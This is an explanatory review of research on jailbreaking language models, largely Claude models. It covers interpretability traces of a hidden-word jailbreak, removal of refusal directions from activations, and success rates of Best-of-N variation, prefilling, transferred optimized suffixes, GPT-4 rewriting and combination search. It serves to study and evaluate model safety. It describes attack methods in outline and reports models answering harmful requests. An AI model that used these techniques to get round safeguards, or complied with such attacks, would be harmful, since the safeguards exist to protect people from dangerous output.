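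The argument would also change how we should interpret some attack success rates. When a judge counts a general answer to a question that honest people often ask as a jailbreak, the model may have been following a sensible policy. This matters most for learning questions and questions about the past, and least for encoded prompts, which few honest users have reason to send.

However, the argument strictly applies only to identical text, and most attacks leave traces. Xu and colleagues' own attack uses a language model to surround a request with plausible detail, such as a story about a detective. On the same 100 requests, its two versions passed the general filter 96% and 87% of the time. The researchers then gave two filters a description of the attack's typical features. These let through only 8% to 25% of the prompts, so the prompts were distinguishable, at least to filters that had this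 description.

Xu and colleagues did not measure how many innocent requests the improved filters would also block. If the filters rarely block real novelists and worried parents, then the wording does reveal intent, and better training could teach a model to recognize it. If they block many of those people, then the low pass rates came with the wrongful refusals that the argument predicts. The answer may also differ by request. Many honest people ask how a type of crime works, but far fewer need exact quantities or working code, so asking for such details is evidence of harmful intent.

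## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak works?

The explanations so far rest mostly on models' replies, but researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it processes a jailbreak. In a jailbreak that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model didn't put the pieces of a hidden word together until it wrote the word out, so at first it had no complete harmful request to refuse. In open models, other jailbreaks leave an internal signal of harm in place but weaken the refusal that normally follows it.

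### How the tracing works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning because each neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a partial substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or the start of a sentence.

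An attribution graph then shows which features contributed to an output token and which other features they acted through. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the real model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model output "Sacramento".

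The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. It also takes the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, as given, so a graph can show that information reached a token but not why attention moved it there.

### A hidden word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The jailbreak hid the name of a weapon in the first letters of the words in a phrase, the way "cold apples thaw" hides "cat". It also discouraged the model from solving the puzzle step by step. The attack only partly worked, since the model wrote the word and gave one sentence of basic information, but then declined to go into detail.

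When the request was written plainly, features for the weapon and features for making something together activated features for dangerous requests, then more general ones for harmful requests and refusals. These made the response likely to start with "I", as Claude's refusals usually do.

With the jailbreak, that chain did not start. In the harmless example, one group of features would detect the C from "cold" and make an output starting with C more likely, while other groups would do the same for A and T. Each group acted on the output separately, and nothing inside the model combined the letters into the idea of a cat. The model's spelling fits this account, since it almost always got the first three letters of the real word right but had roughly a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong.

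Once the model had written the word, it could process the word like any other text, but it still did not refuse. Two features that may relate to harmful requests were active, but at only about 30% and 10% of their level for the plain request. The model produced the next few words mainly by copying and following grammar. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had represented the weapon and a request for instructions without connecting the two. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making the weapon just after the model wrote the weapon's name, which could produce an immediate refusal. Activating features for the name alone raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

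The model made the connection when it restated the request at the start of its answer. The features for making the weapon then reached about 80% of their level for the plain request. By that point the model was partway through a sentence, and its chance of stopping to refuse was about 5%. A little later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving specifics. After the first specific detail, nearly every plausible continuation finished the clause or sentence.

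The model was able to change course when it began the next sentence. Features for a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to produce "However", and the model then refused. Discouraging punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, as expected if sentence breaks help the model refuse. But the graph doesn't capture the whole mechanism. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features, the model refused directly if they held attention fixed, but kept answering if they let attention change too.

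Both failure modes that Wei and colleagues describe seem to occur here. The request first arrives in a form that does not trigger a refusal, and then the model's tendency to finish a fluent sentence outweighs its tendency to refuse.

This is the most direct evidence about a Claude 3 class model, but it concerns one prompt. Replacing even one word of the phrase made a refusal very likely when the model restated the request. The result may also not apply to full ciphers. If the reply is also encoded, the model never restates the request in plain words, which could remove the cue that led to the refusal here. That would fit the finding that Base64 worked better on Claude v1.3 when both the question and the answer were encoded, but Lindsey and colleagues did not trace such a prompt.

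### A direction for refusal

Outside researchers cannot read Claude's activations, so most of this work uses open models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 of them, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They treated each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find how refusals differ from ordinary replies, they averaged the activations just after harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

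r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They chose the most effective r from several layers and positions in each model, then tested it in two ways. The first test removed the part of every activation x that lies along r. If u is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · u) × u

In two dimensions, with u pointing straight up, the point (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). After this change, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused. The second test added r to the activations for harmless requests, and the models began refusing them. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

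Permanently removing the direction barely changed most scores on general ability tests, so the edit seems fairly specific to refusal. But edited models could still refuse. The smallest Llama 2 model, once edited, gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests without its usual system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it.

Arditi and colleagues also studied one actual jailbreak, a string of optimized characters added to requests sent to a small Qwen model. The string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while a random string of the same length did not. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added characters. This result comes from one string on one model, and the string was not an encoded prompt or a hypothetical scenario.

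Later work has confirmed that such directions control refusal, but has found more than one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, covering cases such as hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Even so, adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the refusals differed mainly in style.

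Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or asked for something they could not do. A single direction is therefore an effective way to control refusals, but it leaves out much of how a model arrives at one.

Across 200 harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals. These features fell into several loose groups, with features for particular dangers feeding into general features for harmful requests. Feature sets trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The researchers infer that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of harm, and that later training connects those harms to refusal.

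### Harm without refusal

If recognizing harm and refusing are separate but connected processes, a jailbreak could keep the model from recognizing the harm or stop that recognition from leading to a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that both are possible. Pushing a model's activations along a direction for harmfulness made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm.

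Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of open Llama and Qwen models. They took readings at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, and again during the reply. These are the results for the Llama model, and the Qwen model showed similar patterns:

| Prompt | Harm signal before reply | Refusal signal before reply | Signals during reply |
|---|---|---|---|
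| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Both strong |
| Unrestricted persona | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting by a language model | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

Of these, the disguised code is the closest to an encoded prompt. It looked much like a harmless request by both measures until the model began to answer, and only then did signs of harm appear. The same happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal often appears too late in the reply to change its course.

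The rewritten requests are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this account, because they succeeded even though the refusal signal was active beforehand. Evidently, that signal alone does not determine whether a model refuses. The researchers defined harm during the reply by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so the harm signal measured at that stage may partly reflect the kind of text the model is writing. Still, when they trained the models to activate the two signals together, average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, which suggests that the connection between the signals matters.

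Earlier studies disagreed about whether jailbreaks hide a request's harmfulness from the model. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites some studies that found jailbreaks weaken the harm signal, and another that found the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Both findings can be true if the studies used different attacks.

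Kumar and Ahuja explain jailbreaks one at a time. They compare a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses, then copy individual features from the plain case into the jailbreak until the model refuses again. On a Llama model, this took six changes on average, whereas older methods usually failed even after twenty. So a successful jailbreak may differ from a refused request in only a few ways that matter, and those can vary from prompt to prompt.

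Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) doubt that suppression is the main mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, they found that success on Llama 2 correlated (0.46) with changes in the paths between features, but not with the number of suppressed features. Only 4 of the 30 prompts in that test succeeded, and the researchers compared each with a harmless request, so some of the changes may come from the difference in subject.

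### Why the first words matter

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2 and Gemma models. To measure the change, they compared a model's predictions before and after safety training at each token of a harmful answer:

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the next token w, q(w) is the probability the original model gives it, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical.

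This shallowness may come from the training examples, since people rarely write ones in which the model gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. Reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely trained to stop partway. Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions.

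*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) also suggests that the start of a response matters. It identifies a small network within a Llama 2 model that makes the model comply with jailbreaks. Disabling this network only while the model predicted its first token made the model considerably more resistant.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) refines the idea of shallowness. It reports that internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. These signs are much easier to detect if researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A model can therefore represent a reply as harmful, even deep into it, and still continue.

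Safety training does not have to be shallow, either. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with standard training on three models. Over the whole reply, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, and the difference was nearly as large between tokens 20 and 100.

Qi and colleagues did not run these measurements on Claude, but they pointed out that Anthropic's interface let developers write the start of Claude's reply, which would allow the same kind of attack. The traced jailbreak suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku's training affected somewhat more than the first few words of a reply, since the model refused after a full sentence of an answer. The training did not reliably stop the model in the middle of that sentence.

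### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a signal learned from some of them should predict the success of others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this on five open models in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They put each of 300 harmful requests into 36 forms, one plain and 35 jailbreaks, for a total of 10,800 attempts per model. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the reply will be harmful.

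The table gives the range of accuracy for three types of probe. "Known" means the training data included the jailbreak method, and "new" means the researchers left it out. In the tests on known methods, guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Known methods | New methods, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
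| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The exception, Ministral, had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. The probes had picked up something that affects behavior, because using the best type of probe to alter activations raised the rate of harmful answers to 100 plain requests from 21% to 41%, or lowered it to about 5%.

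Part of the gap may have less interesting explanations. A probe can do well on known methods by identifying the method and learning how often it works, which doesn't help with a new method. The test sets for new methods also seem to have contained every request rather than equal numbers of successes and failures, so a probe trained on balanced data could score below 50% merely because successes were rarer or more common. The researchers acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not find.

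Probes can also respond to features as simple as prompt length. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, studied two open safety classifiers and 19 ways of encoding or wrapping requests. An ordinary statistical test suggested that a probe could detect harmful content in 17 conditions for one classifier and 12 for the other. Controlling for length reduced these counts to 6 and 7, and further checks reduced them again. Harmful content remained clearly detectable in text interleaved with invisible characters, yet the classifiers passed 7 or 8 of every 100 such prompts whose content they had apparently represented. For genuine ciphers, the probes could not show whether the classifiers had represented the content.

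*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds that activations reliably separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. This is compatible with Kirch and colleagues' findings, because recognizing an attempted jailbreak is a different task from predicting whether it will succeed.

### Is there one explanation for codes and stories?

The probing study by Kirch and colleagues is evidence against a single simple signal for all jailbreaks, but it did not directly compare encoded prompts with hypothetical scenarios. It held out only the ten most successful methods, one at a time, so it never held out Base64, which was among the least successful. Small open models are a poor substitute for Claude here because many cannot decode the prompts. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B could not decode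 Base64 either.

The same study suggests that a model may still use the same parameters to write a harmful answer, even if an encoded prompt and a story get past its refusal in different ways. The study removed parameters involved in producing harmful text from two larger Qwen models, then sent them 150 harmful requests in Base64. The share of replies above a low harm threshold fell from 20.9% to 2.0% on one model and from 17.8% to 3.1% on the other.

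Encoded prompts and hypothetical scenarios probably get past a model's refusal mechanism in different ways. In the Claude trace and the disguised-code test, the model did not fully represent a harmful request when it began to reply. With the persona, it represented the harm, but the refusal signal was weak. But a persona is only a rough guide to other hypothetical scenarios. For questions about the past, the closest evidence is that OpenAI's o1 models described requests as potentially harmful and answered them anyway. Fiction could work either way, depending on whether the story hides the harm or makes it seem acceptable.

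## Why does a model that resists simple attacks fall to a determined attacker?

An attacker needs only one success, so the model has to refuse every attempt. A determined attacker can send many versions of a request, develop a prompt on a different model, or have a language model rewrite the prompt until it works. These methods can succeed far more often than a simple attack. On the same fifty harmful requests, one prepared prompt never worked on Claude 3 Opus, a second method worked on 80%, and a third worked on all of them.

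### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 25 attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that refuses 19 out of 20 attempts may look safe in a test that sends each request once, but an attacker who keeps trying would usually get an answer.

Real attempts do not follow the formula exactly, partly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the requests and no chance on the rest. The average is still 5%, but 25 attempts succeed on 93% of the easier half and none of the harder half, or only 46% of all requests. For a given average, retrying helps an attacker less when the chances vary more between requests.

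Attempts on one request can also be correlated. If an attacker sends an identical prompt to a model that always gives the same reply, 25 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts can differ only through random changes to the prompt or randomness in the model or its defenses. Varied attempts can do better than repeated ones. For every request to Claude v1.3, at least one of 28 different attacks succeeded, although most of the attacks worked on only a minority of requests.

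*Depth, Not Breadth* also gives a way to calculate the success rate for a small attack budget from a longer series of attempts. If M attempts on a request produced k successes, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in 100 attempts and a budget of 25, the chance is 58%. Averaging this figure over all requests gives the attack success rate.

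### Random variations of one request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies mostly on repetition. A program makes random changes to a request's spelling and capitalization, sends it, and has a judge check the reply. For example, a harmless question might become "wHat is the cpaital oF FRance?", which a person can still read. The program repeats this process until it gets a harmful answer or runs out of attempts. It uses the replies only to decide when to stop, so this is the most basic kind of adaptive attack.

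The test used 159 plainly worded HarmBench requests, leaving out the copyright and contextual ones. Sent once and unaltered, they got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time, which is one request. With random variations, the share of the 159 requests that succeeded was as follows:

| Attempts allowed per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5% | 57.9% |
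| 100 | 41.2% | 65.8% |
| 250 | 50.0% | 75.2% |
| 500 | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 84.8% |
| 7,200 | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked every one it flagged. This check matters because a judge is more likely to make at least one mistake over 10,000 attempts. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete. They estimated that attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the judge, cost about $14 for 100 attempts and $1,352 for 10,000.

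The figures for fewer than 10,000 attempts are probably too high. Hughes and colleagues ran one series of attempts per request, stopped it at the first success, and estimated these figures by drawing attempts at random from that series. If the first success came at attempt 200, a random draw of 50 attempts would include it a quarter of the time, even though the first 50 attempts had all failed. The figures for 10,000 attempts do not have this problem.

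To test whether the variations mattered, the researchers also sent each unaltered request 500 times. The variations succeeded much more often on every model, but the size of the gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unclear. The paper's text gives success rates at 500 attempts of 68% for Claude and 56% for GPT-4o, while its cost table gives 57% for Claude and 66% for GPT-4o. The two models seem to be swapped in the text. If so, the variations multiplied Claude's success rate by about 22, and otherwise by 3.5.

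The researchers also repeated the attack with the models' randomness set to the minimum. The success rate on Opus fell by only 0.7 percentage points, so the random changes to the prompt were enough to make the attempts differ.

Few of the altered prompts worked reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another hundred times at normal randomness, it got a harmful answer 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% on Opus. For most of the other models, the figure was between 15% and 26%. Still, a variation that had worked once on a Claude model was far more likely to succeed than a new one. The chance of success therefore depends on the version of a request as well as the request itself. The researchers found no pattern to which versions worked.

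### A curve that predicts larger budgets

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula, called a power law, fits the success rates well:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first and last rows in the table above give a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve the left side. A curve through those two points predicts a success rate of 62.3% at 1,000 attempts, compared with 62.7% in the table.

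If every request had the same chance of succeeding on each attempt, a success rate of 33.5% after 50 attempts would mean a chance of about 0.8% per attempt, and 500 attempts would succeed on 98% of requests. The actual rate in the table is 56.6%, and most of the difference must come from requests that are much harder than average. Hughes and colleagues also found that largely the same requests are hard for different models. When they ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed, the correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8.

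A developer could use the curve to estimate from a small attack how often a large one would succeed. The researchers used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success rates at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text prompts. The predictions tended to be too low for the more vulnerable models, partly because the method treated any request that had not yet succeeded as one that never would.

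*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Averaging over requests with different chances of success is known to produce curves that look like power laws, even when each request follows the ordinary formula for repeated attempts. The curve may therefore reflect the mix of requests in HarmBench as much as the model. It can still predict results accurately for the same requests, but a different set could produce a different curve. For the same reason, the curve is weak evidence for Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that the attack may eventually succeed on any request.

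Random variation can also be combined with other attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. It succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. Adding it to random variation raised the success rate after 6,000 attempts from 74% to 89%, and the combined attack reached 74% after only about 220 attempts. An attack that rarely succeeds alone can therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts another attack needs.

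Taught codes and stacked transformations likewise owed much of their success on the Claude 3 models to retrying.

### A prompt developed on another model

Repeating the same attack wastes attempts if the attacker can learn from each one. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adapted their methods to each model but used the same prompt for every request. The prompt combined familiar techniques: rules against refusing, a required opening for the reply, and a label marking the request as hypothetical. It ended with a string of characters meaningless to people.

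A program found the string by trial and error. It changed a few tokens at random and kept a change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which OpenAI's interface provided and Anthropic's did not. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to find a string and sent it to the Claude models.

The researchers used fifty AdvBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the reply the maximum score of 10. The table gives the share of the fifty requests that succeeded. For the last column, the researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling.

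| Model | GPT-4's prompt, one try | Same, with the rules in the system prompt | Better arrangement, up to 100 tries | Prefilling, up to 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4% | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The headline results for the borrowed prompt (98%, 100%, 0% and 96%) depend on where the researchers placed its parts and how often they retried. For Haiku, moving the rules to the system prompt raised the first-try success rate from 4% to 68%.

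Retrying helped some models much more than others. With the whole prompt in the user's message, the success rate for Haiku rose from 4% on the first try to 30% after ten and 52% after a hundred. If every request had a 4% chance on each try, the rates would have been 34% and 98%, so some requests were much harder than others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same setup, the rate was 78% after both one try and ten, and 82% after a hundred, so nearly every request either worked on the first try or hardly ever worked.

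The string seems to account for most of the effect on the two smaller models. Without it, what appears to be the same prompt, with the rules in the system prompt, succeeded in a single try on 0% of requests to Haiku, 2% to Claude 3 Sonnet and 48% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Opus refused every request made with the borrowed prompt, even after a hundred tries in both arrangements. But prefilling succeeded on 76% of the requests on the first try and on all of them within ten tries. A developer who had tested only the borrowed prompt might have concluded that Opus was immune.

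### Writing the start of the reply

Prefilling the start of a reply works better than telling the model how to begin, because the model has no chance to refuse the instruction. It also replaces the first few tokens the model would have written, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training in open models mostly affects those tokens.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried prefilling without their rules. With up to ten tries per request, they got answers that GPT-4 rated fully harmful for 98% of requests to Haiku, 80% to Claude 3 Sonnet, 96% to Opus and 66% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure for Haiku is doubtful, since a simpler judge that searches for refusal phrases counted only 32%. The two judges agreed much more closely on the full attack, where the phrase search found success rates of 86% to 98% on the four models.

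Anthropic's interface no longer allows prefilled replies on its recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request that prefills the reply returns an error on those models, as it did on Claude Fable 5. An April 2026 release note from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, already describes prefilling as unsupported on Claude 4.6 and later models. Anthropic still documents the feature for models that support it, because developers also used it for harmless purposes such as fixing the format of an answer.

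Blocking the feature removes the attack that worked on every Claude 3 model in the study. It does not change how the models behave, so it offers no protection against an attacker who gets the model to write an agreeable opening itself.

### Prompts that GPT-4 rewrote

An attacker can also have a language model rewrite the prompt. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) introduced a method for this called IRIS. The attacker first asks a model why it refused a prompt and has it write a new version, up to four times. Once the model gives a longer reply than a brief refusal, the attacker then asks it to rate how harmful that reply is and to write a more harmful one. With this method, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 98% of fifty AdvBench requests, after an average of 6.7 messages.

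The rewriting stage did not work on the Claude 3 models, so Ramesh and colleagues sent Claude the prompts that two OpenAI models had rewritten and carried out only the second stage on Claude.

| Model that rewrote the prompts | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 94% |

The paper gives Claude 3 Sonnet's result as 94% in some places and 92% in others because the two figures refer to different sets of prompts. A human annotator, rather than an automated judge, assessed the answers.

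The requests were the same 50 that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. Opus had refused all of them when they came with the string from GPT-4, but it answered 40 after GPT-4 Turbo reworded each one separately. Claude received only the finished prompts, so a developer counting refusals on its own model would not have seen the failed versions.

The researchers also tested the second stage by itself. They gave each model a safe answer to the request, an unrelated text, or a stock refusal, and asked it to rate the text and make it more harmful. This never worked on Opus, so the attack on Opus depended on the rewritten prompt. On Claude 3 Sonnet, it worked for 84%, 82% and 60% of requests, respectively. Asking Sonnet for a more harmful version of almost any text was usually enough, and GPT-4's rewriting added little.

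### Searching for combinations

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for combinations of known techniques. It introduces a small programming language in which each attack is a sequence of text transformations, such as an encoding, a persona or a translation. A language model is shown examples of earlier sequences and proposes new ones. The system tests each proposal on a few requests and adds the better ones to the examples, so later proposals can build on what has worked.

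The Claude models were among the targets. To compare the results fairly, the researchers ran the ten best attacks found for each model, along with 22 attacks published by others, on fifty AdvBench requests.

| Model | Best published attack | Best attack found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |

On a test made up of the 22 published attacks, Claude 3 Sonnet would have looked almost perfectly safe. The search combined much the same techniques in new ways, and the best combination worked on 22 of the 50 requests. Attacks that combined more transformations tended to succeed more often. The best attacks on one model rarely worked as well on others, although attacks on one Claude model sometimes worked on the other.

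Claude's resistance made the search longer. The system needed more than 60 rounds to find twenty attacks on Claude 3 Sonnet with an average success rate above 80%, compared with fewer than ten rounds for GPT-4o. The success rates measured during the search were much higher than the final 44%, partly because each came from only five requests, and choosing the best of many small samples favors lucky ones.

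Another reason is that Anthropic detected the repeated harmful content and added safety filters to the researchers' account before they collected the figures in the table. The figures are therefore not comparable with the rates for other companies' models, and Doumbouya and colleagues could not measure how well the attacks would have worked without those filters. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the target stays the same, but an attacker who makes thousands of attempts on a monitored service may face new defenses partway through.

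The rates also depend on GPT-4's imperfect labeling of replies as harmful or harmless. When people checked a sample, their consensus was that only 72% of the replies GPT-4 had labeled harmful were harmful, and that it had missed 24% of the harmful ones. Errors of that size make the exact rates uncertain but could hardly explain the difference between 2% and 44%.

### The same gap on the models of 2026

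Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks on three newer Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of attack:

- Fixed transformations apply the same change to every request. There were six, including Base64, ciphers and a role-play template.
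- One-shot persuasion has a language model reword each request once, with an appeal to authority, a role or a hypothetical setting, for example.
- Iterative rewriting has a language model read each refusal and revise the prompt.
- Tree search develops several prompts at once, keeps the promising ones and drops the rest.

Five models from five companies judged every reply that an automatic scorer had flagged, and a reply counted as harmful if at least four of them agreed. Each cell shows the success rate and the number of successes.

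| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | Not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |

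The denominators differ because each request appears six times in the first row, once for each transformation, while a single tree search includes many prompts. Even if every success in the first row came from a different request, fixed transformations would have worked on only 1.0% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. Tree search would still have succeeded at least eight times as often on Opus 4.8 and more than twenty times as often on Fable 5.

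Simple encoded prompts have therefore almost stopped working on these two models. The result doesn't extend to every encoded prompt, because Franco used h4rm3l's fixed transformations but not its search for combinations, and did not test ciphers taught within the prompt.

Hypothetical scenarios have remained more effective, at least when a language model writes one for each request. They belong mainly to the persuasion family here, which did nearly as well as tree search on Fable 5.1. A fixed role-play template and a tailored scenario are both fiction, but safety training seems to affect them very differently.

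Tree search also doesn't seem to owe most of its success to learning from refusals. About half of its successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, when the attacking model had presumably not yet seen a refusal. It probably succeeded mainly because it wrote several versions for each particular request. An attacker may therefore need less determination than the name "adaptive attack" suggests.

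### How far to trust the 2026 figures

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is the weakest. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, with a newer attacking model. Both attackers were open Qwen models with their refusals removed, but the newer one may write better prompts. For tree search, the model that scored replies during the search also changed.

Successes rose eighteenfold for persuasion but less than twofold for tree search, and on child safety the rate for tree search roughly halved. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise all the success rates by a similar amount. The uneven changes therefore make it less likely that the attacker explains everything. However, the quality of the attacker's writing probably matters more in persuasion, where it gets one try, than in a search that can discard bad prompts. Nobody has run the newer attacker on Fable 5,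 which would settle the question.

The models also differed in how often they replied at all. In the two attack families that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 gave a reply in 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76% and Fable 5 in 56%. An empty reply can't be harmful. Counting only attempts that got a reply, the rates change as follows:

| Attack, replies only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
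| One-shot persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Franco concludes that the models differ in their resistance to persuasion but hardly at all in their resistance to tree search. That may be true of the models' own judgment once they answer. But an empty reply is still a failure for the attacker, so the original rates are the better guide to what attacks achieve. Some of the empty replies may come from the safety classifiers that Anthropic runs on both Fable models.

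The ranking also depends on how strict the judges are. One of the five confirmed only 20% of the flagged replies, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%. Attacks combining persuasion and tree search succeeded least often against Fable 5, however many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three had to agree, but slightly better when one or two were enough.

Several other limits affect the absolute rates more than the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The judges never saw replies that the first scorer had missed, so the true rates may be higher, but nobody has checked the confirmed answers against human judgment on a large scale. Franco gives no success rate for the plain requests, some of which the models might have answered without any attack. The tests of iterative rewriting covered only 38 of the set's 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5.

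### What a low score on a fixed test means

A score close to zero on a fixed set of attacks shows that those attacks rarely work on requests like the ones in the set. This is useful because many people who try to jailbreak a model will copy a published prompt and give up if it fails. The developer can also rerun the test on each new version to catch old weaknesses that have returned. A model that resists these attacks also takes more effort to jailbreak, as the long search for attacks on Claude 3 Sonnet shows.

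A model can resist every attack in a small test and still have a meaningful chance of failing on each attempt. If none of fifty requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, with 95% confidence. If every request had that chance on each independent attempt, an attacker who tried each one 25 times would succeed at least once on 78% of them. A larger test set narrows the range, but measuring how quickly success grows with the number of attempts requires trying each request repeatedly.

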